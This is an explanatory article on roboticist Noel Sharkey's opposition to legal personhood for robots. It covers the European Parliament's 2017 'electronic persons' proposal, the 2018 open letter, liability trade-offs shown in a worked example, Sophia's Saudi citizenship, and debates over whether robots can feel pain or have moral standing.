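# Noel Sharkey's opposition to legal personhood for robots

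## Noel Sharkey and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

Noel Sharkey is a British roboticist and an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He is also known as a judge on the television robot-combat contest *Robot Wars*. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics campaigning for limits on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2015 he co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which stresses the accountability of the people who design, build, sell and use robots.

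Sharkey opposes making robots legal persons. He argues that the idea lets manufacturers avoid responsibility for what they sell, and that displays of humanlike robots mislead lawmakers about what such machines are. The idea became a political question in Europe on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asking the European Commission to consider, among other things, a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, and a different part of the resolution comes closest to what Sharkey fears.

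### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Human beings qualify (lawyers call them natural persons), and so do companies. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe money to a customer who slipped on its floor. If it runs out of money, the customer usually cannot claim the shareholders' houses, because shareholders lose only what they put in. Lawmakers gave companies personhood because owners, creditors and courts find it convenient to deal with a single holder of assets and debts, not because anyone supposes that companies have feelings. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* compares the proposed status for robots to this corporate personhood.

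Companies usually have both legal personhood and limited liability, but the two are separate. English law allows unlimited companies, which are legal persons whose members must cover the debts if the company fails. Maritime law caps what a shipowner has to pay after an accident without requiring the ship to be a legal person.

Arguments about robot personhood often conflate three questions: who pays when a robot causes damage, what legal rights the robot has, and whether it has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter in their own right, regardless of the law. Answering one does not settle the others. Compulsory motor insurance compensates victims of road accidents without giving cars rights. A company has property rights but no moral standing. Most people would grant a dog moral standing because it can suffer, but most legal systems treat it as property.

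Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted an early objection to the 2017 proposal, which was that giving person status to something neither living nor conscious would mean that "humankind would likely be demoted to the rank of a machine." This objection confuses moral standing with compensation, which is the subject of the clause it attacks. The worry has some basis, since the word "person" may well carry moral weight with the public whatever lawyers mean by it, but it needs a different argument from the worry about manufacturers.

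### How the resolution came about

The European Parliament's robotics resolution asked the Commission to propose legislation, which, with few exceptions, only the Commission can do. According to the study *European civil law rules in robotics*, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015, which delivered a draft on 31 May 2016. The rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's text and steers it through, was Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats. Her text was published twice before the final vote, first as the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) and then, after colleagues had amended it, as the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The committee backed the amended version on 12 January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present in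 favour, according to Genethique's *European Parliament*, a hostile commentary.

The full Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Its press release from the day of the vote, which EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) reprinted, gives a conflicting count of 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. In both counts, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. The Commission did not have to follow the recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused.

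In the press release after the vote, Delvaux said she was disappointed that a coalition of liberals and conservatives had refused to consider how robots might affect the job market. Her public complaint did not concern electronic persons.

### The reasoning

The European Parliament makes its case for new rules in the recitals, the "whereas" clauses that open the resolution. In recital AA, it defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without external control. In recital AB, it adds that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be regarded as a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user. This raises doubt about whether ordinary liability rules are enough when nobody can trace the cause of an accident to a particular human.

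Recital AF states outright that the traditional rules will not suffice where a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who has to provide compensation. According to recital AI, robots that learn from their own experience will behave in ways nobody could foresee, and the existing framework does not cover the resulting damage. That framework was mainly the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which, as recital AH points out, requires an injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them.

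A delivery robot might learn over several weeks that cutting across a driveway saves time, and then knock down a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's wrist. The manufacturer can argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner followed the instructions. Neither was careless, so the cyclist has no one obvious to sue.

This is a real problem, but recital AF overstates it. The manufacturer and the owner can still be identified. Fault is missing, and perhaps a provable defect, but the law has long dealt with missing fault through strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof that they did anything wrong. The members accepted in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and they noted in paragraph 54 that strict liability requires proof only of the damage and of the causal link. The recitals therefore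 make a fair case for a clearer rule about which human or company pays, but they don't show that the robot has to be the one paying.

The Parliament's list of "smart robot" features in paragraph 1 is also loose. It requires at least a minor physical support, which excludes pure software, but makes self-learning optional. A machine could therefore count as a smart robot without self-learning, the one feature on which recital AI depends. Several of these recitals were contentious enough that the Parliament voted on them separately. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists votes on AB, AC, AD and AF.

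### The six options of paragraph 59

Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59, in which the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law. It gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance covered the damage;
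- (c) limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user if they pay into a compensation fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular contributions over the robot's lifetime;
- (e) a registration number tying each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damage to property;
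- (f) "in the long run," a specific legal status, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause.

Five of the six options concern insurance and funds, including (c), which would let a manufacturer that pays into a fund cap its liability at that contribution. A lawmaker could enact (c) without making any robot a person of any kind. Enacting (f) without (c) would make the robot liable alongside its manufacturer but would not reduce the manufacturer's own liability.

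That second combination is a bit artificial, however. A robot has no money of its own, so an electronic person could pay for damage only if it had a fund behind it, which means something like (b), (d) and (e). The people paying into the fund would want to know whether their liability ended with their contribution. Together, (c) and (f) look much like a company with shareholders. Sharkey's charge that personhood frees manufacturers from liability is therefore a reasonable reading of the whole package, but a poor reading of clause (f) alone.

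The members also set limits in paragraph 52. Whatever solution the Commission chose, the law should not restrict the type or extent of the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent did the harm, except in cases of property damage. The injured cyclist could still claim in full for the wrist, but compensation for the bicycle might be capped. Delvaux's 2016 draft had made this distinction in the limited-liability option itself, where the limits of the fund capped only claims for property damage. The adopted version of (c) omitted the distinction, so (c) seems to limit every kind of liability when read without paragraph 52. Paragraph 52 protects what the victim receives but does not settle how much of it the manufacturer pays.

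Under paragraph 56, liability should be proportional to the instructions given to the robot and to its autonomy, and the longer someone has trained it, the greater that trainer's responsibility. "At least at the present stage," the members added, the responsible party must be a human and not a robot. Elsewhere they called it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times, and the annex to the Delvaux report states that its code of conduct should "consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents." That line is consistent with the position of Sharkey's own foundation. But the qualifier about the present stage leaves room for the "long run" of clause (f), so a critic who wants legal personhood for robots ruled out can fairly complain that the Parliament left it possible.

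### What changed between the draft and the vote

The 2016 draft went further. In the option that later became 59(f), Delvaux proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations, including that of making good any damage." The committee removed "specific rights and obligations" at some point between the end of May 2016 and its report of 27 January 2017. In that report, electronic persons are simply responsible for making good the damage, the status is deferred to "the long run," and the Commission should only "possibly" apply electronic personality to robots that make decisions or deal with others independently. The full Parliament adopted the committee's wording of the clause unchanged.

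The recitals changed in the same way. The draft had called for rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, "partly or entirely," for its acts, and had described robots' legal status as an increasingly urgent question. It had raised the question of whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. In a remark on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, it had even allowed that robots might one day become self-aware. The final text dropped all of this. Some of the cuts came from opponents. The committee's amendments, in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), include two from Gilles Lebreton, each deleting one of the two recitals on legal status, and one from Therese Comodini Cachia and Tadeusz Zwiefka whose wording is close to the final recital AB. One of Delvaux's own amendments deleted the sentence about the urgency of legal status. Another introduced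 into the electronic-persons option the milder idea of updating the law once robots more autonomous than anyone could then predict became possible, though Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* leaves unclear whether she meant this to replace the original proposal or to stand beside it.

In the draft, the compensation fund was to serve not only victims but also "various financial operations in the interests of the robot," such as investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. The adopted text cut the second purpose, but option (b) still contains "not only" without a "but also" after it.

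The committee removed the explicit rights but left at least one implied, because anything that has to pay compensation must hold money, and holding money is a legal right. It did remove the open-ended promise of further rights and the idea of a robot that earns and invests on its own account. The adopted clause does not address moral standing.

Sharkey's main concern is whether manufacturers remain responsible for their robots, and the changes to the draft were mixed on this point. The biggest change favours him. The draft had said that the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be," which is very close to the way of escaping responsibility that he describes. Paragraph 56 of the final text instead makes the trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's autonomy. However, the draft had called for strict liability "as a rule," while the adopted text only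 asks the Commission to evaluate whether to apply strict liability or a "risk management approach," which focuses on whoever is best able to minimise the risk. The adopted resolution also omits the seventh option in the committee's report, a way for consumers to bring collective claims against the makers of malfunctioning machines.

Few people outside the committee could follow these changes as they happened. The committee's amended text was not yet public when it voted in January 2017, so Out-Law described the proposal by quoting the May 2016 draft, including the phrase "specific rights and obligations". Delvaux was still correcting misunderstandings of the proposal in April 2018. Agence Europe's *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports that she answered an open letter against the proposal by insisting that the Parliament had only asked the Commission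 to look into the matter.

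## The 2018 open letter and the question of who pays for a robot's damage

The open letter that Delvaux was answering came from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France and a member of the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on artificial intelligence and robotics, and she feared that it would include legal personality for robots. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), she told colleagues that the Parliament had proposed "the adoption of the legal personality of robots." The Parliament had only requested a study of the idea, as the opening words of clause 59(f) make clear, but she left those words out when she quoted the clause.

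Nevejans already had more than 100 signatures when she wrote the call. On 11 April, Delcker (2018) reported in Politico's *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* that 156 experts from 14 European countries had signed, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. Hansens reported 162 in Agence Europe two days later, and by 8 June there were 257, according to the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Some signatories were organisations, such as the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis.

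The signatories shared the letter's conclusion but had different reasons for signing. In TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, said that the creators of AI are "solely responsible for its actions" and that Europe needed governing principles for AI, not a legal status. A participant in a Utrecht University seminar, writing on the RENFORCE Blog, signed because they thought the Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly before drafting clause 59(f) and worded the clause more cautiously.

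Delcker's Politico article names Sharkey as a signatory of the letter and quotes him, and Gizmodo also lists him. Gizmodo's article cites Politico's, so the two may not be independent, but there is no particular reason to doubt that he signed. Nevejans wrote the letter, and nothing in either article suggests that Sharkey helped to draft it.

### The letter's argument

The signatories began by welcoming European rules for robotics, and they asked lawmakers to consider the societal, psychological and ethical effects of robots without haste. Delcker reports that they thought existing civil law was sufficient, but the text reprinted in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* doesn't include that claim. It ends with a request for a workable legal framework that puts the protection of users and third parties first.

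The letter's signatories rejected clause 59(f), starting with its premise that nobody could prove liability for the damage a self-learning robot causes. In the English wording in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they blamed this belief on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots." They also blamed a superficial understanding of unpredictability and an image of robots taken from science fiction and sensational press announcements. In *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, Cuddy quotes their blunter description of the proposed status as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic."

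The letter contains no evidence for the claim about overrated robots. Two speakers at the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning, made a better case for it by arguing that people could still trace the human involvement in what a robot does. According to the blog post on the seminar, the Parliament defined autonomy so loosely that even the Game of Life, a simulation in which fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, could arguably count as "taking decisions." Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, likewise judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) that writers on the subject often overstate the gaps in accountability.

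An argument that relies on the limits of robots in 2018 weakens as robots improve. Chesterman himself accepts in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the actions of AI systems may be opaque even to their makers. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, gave Gizmodo an argument that should last longer because it doesn't depend on how predictable robots are. She said that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, and we don't hold the cat legally responsible.

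### The three models

The signatories then considered where a legal status for robots could come from, and rejected three models:

- **The natural person.** A robot with this status would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, and this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **The company.** Humans stand behind a company to represent and direct it, and "this is not the case for a robot."
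- **The trust.** In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered trusts too complex, and objected that a trust would not settle who is liable and would still need a human trustee.

The argument about human rights is the weakest part of the letter. Parliament's adopted clause did not propose to treat robots as natural persons, and Delvaux replied that nobody had intended to give them human rights. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was circular, since it amounts to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant a robot's rights might conflict with those of humans, the same is true of all rights.

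The objections to the company and trust models conflict. The signatories rejected the company model because no human stands behind a robot, and the trust model because it would require one. The first claim also fits badly with their earlier argument, which suggests that a responsible human can usually be found. Today's robots have makers and owners, and Delvaux told Politico that an electronic person would remain a machine with a human backing it. Lawmakers could require every electronic person to have a human representative. New Zealand did something similar for the Whanganui River, which is a legal person with human guardians.

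A deeper problem is that the letter assumes a robot would have to take on one of these statuses whole. In *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018), Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, answers the letter by distinguishing a legal person from an accountable agent, which can create rights and obligations in business without being a person. A thing can also be neither, like a dog, and someone else is then responsible for the harm it does. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Pagallo notes that the European Union existed for almost two decades without its own legal personality. In a 2020 article, Chesterman adds that the law either recognises something as a person or does not, but the rights and duties that come with recognition vary widely. Ecuador's constitution, for example, gives nature rights but no duties. Lawmakers could in principle give a robot duties but no rights, though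 Chesterman doubts this would be useful, since a robot that cannot own property cannot pay damages.

Pagallo's alternative to the trust is the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money or property that the head of a household allowed a slave to manage. The slave could trade with it despite not being a legal person. Pagallo wants a modern equivalent so that people who do business with a robot can still get paid without the robot's decisions ruining its owner. Chesterman is unenthusiastic about borrowing from the law of slavery. The *peculium* is also a tool for contracts, so it is of little help to a cyclist whom a robot has knocked down. But like the cap on a shipowner's liability, it limits an owner's losses without creating a legal person, so a ban on electronic persons would not by itself prevent what Sharkey fears.

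Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, has argued that existing law may already let an autonomous system operate through a company. As Chesterman describes the method, someone founds a limited liability company in the United States, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns, which leaves a company with no human members. Chesterman calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured," and a court might well reject it. If it worked, the signatories would be wrong that a company must have humans behind it, and defeating clause 59(f) would not close the loophole.

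Still, neither Pagallo nor Chesterman supports electronic persons, and both come close to the letter's conclusion with better arguments. Pagallo rules out full legal personhood for robots in the foreseeable future. In his 2026 chapter, Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality but that none should do so now. He lists a limited "functional recognition" as one option, under which an AI system could act for humans but never in its own name. He would also accept company structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent.

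### Sharkey's charge against manufacturers

Sharkey told Politico that the Parliament's position was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility." This is the complaint most closely associated with him, but the letter contains no accusation against manufacturers. Nevejans similarly told Politico that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers," but she was describing an effect of the law, while Sharkey also alleged a motive.

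The evidence for the motive is thin. Delcker writes that "some manufacturers and their affiliates" were pushing for the change, but he names none of them, and the advocate he quotes is Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan. The industry representatives who commented publicly on the 2016 draft opposed it. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, a German association that represents companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, said in Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016) that a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the plan would be bureaucratic and stunt robotics development. Susanne Bieller of the trade association EUnited Robotics complained in Science|Business' *Treating robots like electronic people is a bad idea* (2016) that the Parliament was looking for solutions to "problems that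 don't exist yet." Geoff Pegman, managing director of the British company R U Robots, agreed that the politicians were acting too soon.

These objections don't disprove Sharkey's charge against the manufacturers. The draft also proposed a register of robots, a new European agency and a duty to declare the social security contributions that companies saved by using robots. A company could dislike all of that and still welcome a cap on its liability. Schwarzkopf's remark about electronic persons concerned the timing, not the principle. But there is little public evidence that manufacturers were behind the proposal, and Delvaux's preference counts against it. In her reply to the letter, she said she personally favoured the risk-management approach, which would often make the manufacturer responsible when the risk comes from a robot's design.

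Sharkey's claim about the law's effect is stronger, and it doesn't depend on who wanted the law. Chesterman writes in his 2026 chapter that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Supporters of electronic persons suggested to Politico that robots could pay for compulsory insurance out of the wealth they accumulate. But a delivery robot's earnings would otherwise go to its owner, so a human or a company would still be paying.

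Businesses already use separate legal persons to limit their losses, and Chesterman warned in 2020 that electronic persons would create an incentive to shift risk onto them. The law allows companies limited liability because it encourages investment, and there are safeguards. The "Ltd" in a company's name signals limited liability to people who deal with it, and a court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. But creditors can't rely on a court to do so. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that bought tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and Britain's highest court held that the states did not owe the Council's debts. Those creditors had at least chosen to do business with the Council, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robot would have made no such choice.

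Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) take the comparison with companies further in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*. They argue that corporate rights have mainly undermined workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights threaten to shield the AI industry from legal accountability in the same way. This supports Sharkey's general suspicion, but the argument concerns political power more than how a particular liability rule would work. Pagallo concedes that the warning about liability shields has some strength, but thinks it also rests on confusing accountability with personhood.

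The best reply to Sharkey is that electronic persons might help victims who would otherwise get nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) presents the Parliament's aim as the pragmatic one of making some legal person responsible for compensation when nobody can trace the harm to a particular human's fault.

### A worked example

Whether Sharkey or his critics are right depends on what happens to the manufacturer's liability. In an invented example, a street-cleaning robot knocks down a pedestrian, whose medical care and lost earnings come to 800,000 euros. The robot's fund holds 300,000 euros and pays without proof of fault or defect. The manufacturer can afford to pay in full but owes nothing unless the pedestrian proves a defect, as the 1985 directive required. The table gives the average amount the pedestrian recovers in euros, ignoring legal costs.

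| Who is liable | Proof of a defect is certain | One chance in four of proving a defect | Proof is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manufacturer | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Only the robot | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| The robot first, then the manufacturer for the rest | 800,000 | 425,000 | 300,000 |

If the pedestrian can prove a defect, making only the robot liable leads to the outcome Sharkey fears. It costs the pedestrian 500,000 euros and saves the manufacturer 800,000, minus whatever it paid into the fund.

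If a defect is hard to prove, the pedestrian may be better off claiming against the robot. Let *p* be her chance of proving a defect. On average, she can expect 800,000 × *p* from the manufacturer, compared with a guaranteed 300,000 from the robot's fund, so the fund is worth more to her whenever *p* is below 37.5 percent. The Parliament worried, in effect, that *p* would be low for self-learning robots.

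She does best when the robot's fund pays first and the manufacturer remains liable for the rest. She can then expect 300,000 + 500,000 × *p*, which is never less than she would get from either alone. But an insurance policy for 300,000 euros would pay her the same amount as the fund without making the robot a person. Chesterman similarly said in 2020 that personality is "a mere formality" if a central fund makes the payments. Strict liability would help her more, because she could recover the full 800,000 from the manufacturer without proving a defect. A fund would still be useful if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

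The choice of rule also affects how many accidents happen. Darling told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers." Suppose the defect is easy to prove and a better sensor, which costs 100,000 euros, would have prevented the accident. A manufacturer that expects to pay 800,000 euros, or even the remaining 500,000, has good reason to install the sensor. If only the robot is liable, the manufacturer saves nothing by installing it, unless its contributions to the fund rise after an accident, as motor insurance premiums do.

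Paragraph 52 of the Parliament's resolution would have protected this pedestrian's claim in full. But lawmakers could have complied by covering the missing 500,000 euros with public money instead of making the manufacturer pay it.

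## Sophia's Saudi citizenship and whether robots have feelings or moral standing

Sharkey's criticism of manufacturers is about money. He also complains that humanlike robots on public stages mislead lawmakers about what robots are. His main example is Sophia, a robot with a woman's face that Hanson Robotics built.

Sophia first appeared in public in March 2016. Delcker reported that by April 2018 it had received a title from the United Nations and opened the Munich Security Conference. It could answer questions and make convincing facial expressions. *Sophia Robot*, a journal article about the project, describes the robot singing a Björk song to more than 60,000 people at a Hong Kong festival, with its lips slightly out of sync.

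ICT&Health's *The humanoid Sophia is a PR stunt* dates the Saudi citizenship to October 2017. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on the ethics of AI, disputes that Sophia became a citizen, saying in *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (Bryson, 2018) that it received only an "honorary citizenship." She gives no source, and Delcker reports the citizenship without that qualification, so the point remains unsettled. If she is right, Sophia is a poor precedent for giving robots legal rights. Her broader objection applies either way. She argues that Sophia is property, and that citizens whom someone can buy and sell are "antithetical to democracy."

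### Why Sharkey calls show robots dangerous

Sharkey told Politico in April 2018 that he didn't "mind the idea of a show robot at all," but he objected to people taking Sophia to the United Nations and "giving nations the wrong idea of what robotics can do." He added that lawmakers "see this and they believe it, because they're not engineers."

He returned to the subject that November in *Mama Mia It's Sophia*, an article for Forbes. He wrote that earlier show robots had also become celebrities, but that Sophia's creators "may have crossed a line." He argued that businesses and governments were using AI to make decisions about mortgages, job interviews, bail, prison sentences and medical care, and that policymakers needed an accurate picture of the technology. He thought it unclear whether the Hanson team understood the dangers they were creating.

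A minister who thinks Sophia understands questions might also put too much trust in software that scores bail applicants, whether or not any robot has citizenship or legal rights.

Sharkey had held a similar view for a decade. In *Robots are Stupid machines, Dumb machines* (Donde, 2008), an interview for the Economic Times, he said that academic arguments for conscious machines were dangerous because they could mislead policymakers into thinking the machines were intelligent. In *Danger, danger* (Times Higher Education, 2009), he complained that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction." The open letter's signatories later made a similar complaint about the Parliament.

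There is little evidence that robots built for show mislead lawmakers. Sharkey did not name any lawmaker who had been misled in his remarks to Politico, and the dates make it less likely that Sophia led to the European proposal. The Parliament's working group started in 2015, before Sophia's first appearance, and the final vote came eight months before Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship.

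People can also respond to a robot as if it were alive without believing that it is. Robot ethicist Kate Darling once asked workshop participants to "torture and kill" Pleos, toy dinosaurs that squirm when held upside down. They refused, although they agreed that a Pleo was just an unfeeling machine. This complicates the claim that lawmakers believe what they see, but it fits Sharkey's argument in *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (Fleming, 2009), a New Scientist interview, that robotics exploits a natural human habit of seeing animals in things. He compared modern roboticists to Hero of Alexandria, an ancient builder of automata who used illusion to make machines seem alive, and said the field might progress faster if its members admitted to being tricksters.

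In 2018 the World AI Show in Mauritius invited Bryson to a meeting where Sophia would give a keynote. As a practical remedy, she asked the organisers to say who had written the speech and to put one of the robot's programmers on the panel to answer questions. She couldn't travel, but she heard that the organisers had made clear that the keynote was completely scripted and had still introduced Sophia as a Saudi citizen.

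### Diella

In 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. When the organisers of an anti-corruption conference in Vienna planned to put it on a panel that December, Bryson told them they were giving a platform to "a case of regulatory capture and evasion." Sophia's hosts had at least admitted to scripting its appearances, but as far as she knew, nobody had said who was programming Diella or whose wishes it represented. She promised to ask on stage who was responsible for its actions and how its decisions were recorded. She also read UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as forbidding legal personality for AI systems, and wanted to know how a minister could lack it. The organisers dropped Diella from the panel.

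Bryson raised these objections, but they combine Sharkey's two complaints. Sophia's citizenship gave it no decisions to make, whereas a minister makes decisions that someone has to answer for. If Albanians blame the software for a bad decision, its title of minister protects whoever controls it, much as Sharkey fears electronic personhood would protect manufacturers.

### What Sharkey has said about machine minds

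Sharkey dismissed robot rights long before the European Parliament took up the subject. In December 2006 the British government published a commissioned paper suggesting that truly intelligent robots might one day need rights. According to *Human rights for robots?* (Henderson, 2007) in The Times, these rights included the vote, income support and housing. Sharkey and fellow researchers Owen Holland and Alan Winfield attacked the paper in April 2007, before a public debate at London's Science Museum.

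In The Guardian's *Forget robot rights, experts say, use them for public safety* (2007), Sharkey called the idea of machine consciousness and rights "a bit of a fairy tale" and said he wanted a debate about safety instead. He told Henderson that he couldn't rule out machine consciousness, but compared his uncertainty to being unsure about Santa Claus at seven. Winfield raised the worry about responsibility, asking in BBC News' *Robot future poses hard questions* (2007) whose fault it would be if an autonomous robot killed someone.

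Donde's interview in the Economic Times opens with the question of whether human rights will extend to robots, but Sharkey's answers are about intelligence and consciousness. He said that, as someone who was also a psychologist, he wanted "one glimmer of evidence" that a conscious machine was possible.

Sharkey told Fleming in 2009 that the idea of the mind as a kind of computation is "merely an assumption, not a truth." He said the mind could be entirely physical and still be impossible for a computer to recreate. In his view, machines have no will or desire, and the intelligence in an AI system belongs to its designer.

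One blogger, in *Noel Sharkey on AI* (2009), thought this silly. The blogger conceded that a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet, but pointed out that a simulated abacus calculates just as well as a real one. A commenter replied that Sharkey had said "recreated," not "simulated." Much of the dispute over machine feeling is about whether feeling is like calculation, which the right program can actually do, or like rain, which a program can only simulate. Sharkey claimed only that nobody had shown feeling to be like calculation, which is a reason for doubt but not proof that machines can't feel.

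In a CNN interview, *So, how real are robots?* (2010), Sharkey said that robots were "not bright enough to be called stupid" and had more in common with washing machines, but that children still attribute mental states to robots. He also said he was not keen on new legislation and would rather work within the existing legal system, which fits his later opposition to a new legal status for robots.

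### From sentience to moral standing

These remarks point to a short argument:

1. Only something sentient has moral standing.
2. Robots imitate feelings but are not sentient.
3. Therefore robots have no moral standing.

Noel Sharkey states the second premise in interviews. He comes close to the first when he dismisses machine consciousness and rights together, but Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield who has written with him about robots as nannies and carers, argues for it explicitly. In *Could a robot feel pain?* (Amanda Sharkey, 2024), she argues that anything able to feel pain can suffer and should therefore have moral status. She adds that it is unclear why a robot that cannot feel pain would deserve moral concern.

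Legal persons need not have moral standing, so the argument is a reply to someone who wants Sophia to have rights for its own sake, but not to Delvaux. Sentience does not guarantee legal protection either. Amanda Sharkey points out that British law recognises lobsters as sentient, yet boiling them alive is still not a crime.

### Pain in animals and in robots

Amanda Sharkey begins by distinguishing pain from nociception, a reflex response to something harmful. The two usually occur together, but a wounded soldier may feel nothing until the battle is over, and an amputee may feel pain in a missing leg. A robot arm that jerks back from a collision has at most the reflex, without the pain.

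Animals can't report pain either, so biologists run experiments. Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected three groups of trout with bee venom, vinegar or harmless saline, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. The trout that received venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress and reacted abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine returned their behavior to normal. The finding is still controversial. Critics think reflexes explain the behavior and point out that fish lack a neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that birds also lack one, yet scientists accept that birds feel pain.

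From work of this kind, Sneddon and colleagues drew up a list of criteria for animal pain. They look for:

- processing of the harmful signal in brain areas that regulate motivation;
- bodily changes, such as a faster heart rate;
- protective behaviour, such as limping or guarding a wound;
- evidence that painkillers reduce these effects.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch adds that an animal may learn to give itself painkillers, avoid places where it was hurt, or weigh avoiding pain against other things it wants.

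Hui Feng and Yi Zeng ran a network of simulated nerve cells on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When a black object struck its arm, a "pain" module fired, and the robot learned to move away when its camera detected the object again. But a Nao has no nervous system for morphine to act on. Amanda Sharkey concludes that there is no reason to think current or near-future robots can feel pain, and no good reason to try to build ones that can.

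Her comparison is a good argument against inferring pain from a yelp, but it is less convincing as evidence that a machine could never feel. Biologists devised the criteria for animals whose nerves resemble ours, and requiring a machine to have a nervous system comes close to assuming that only living things have feelings.

She has a separate argument for that assumption, drawing on a 2001 paper by Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke. A living body maintains itself, and its cells work together to keep it whole. A robot, like a car, depends on parts from elsewhere, and an engineer can add or remove a sensor without disturbing any such unity. On this view, a robot has a body only in a weak sense. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs connects the point to feeling by treating hunger, thirst and satisfaction as the ways a living body experiences keeping itself in balance.

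But if feeling depends on self-maintenance, engineers might be able to build robots that maintain themselves. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed vulnerable robots that must regulate their internal state to survive, in the hope that they would develop something equivalent to feeling. Such robots would still have no living cells, but the argument against robot feelings is incomplete without a reason why cells are necessary.

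### Replies to the argument

The legal scholar John Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like a being that already has it. He rejects the search for inner properties as the way to decide moral status. In his example, someone discovers that their loving spouse is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy, and he thinks it would be cruel to stop caring about the spouse for that reason.

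Jilles Smids answers that a robot's design is evidence too. If a robot dog whimpers when someone kicks it, the most likely explanation is that its engineers designed it to. Danaher's example leaves out design, because nobody built the alien to imitate love. Amanda Sharkey adds that Danaher is vague about who would judge whether the behaviour is similar enough, and over what period.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo replies that, when in doubt, he prefers to treat a being as sentient, or else to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient, and would matter as much as a dog if it were, it has a thousandth of a dog's moral weight. That is easy to ignore, but a million such robots would together have the moral weight of a thousand dogs. Sharkey, who was only "fairly sure," can't avoid this calculation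 by pointing to his doubts, though he could insist that the probability is far lower.

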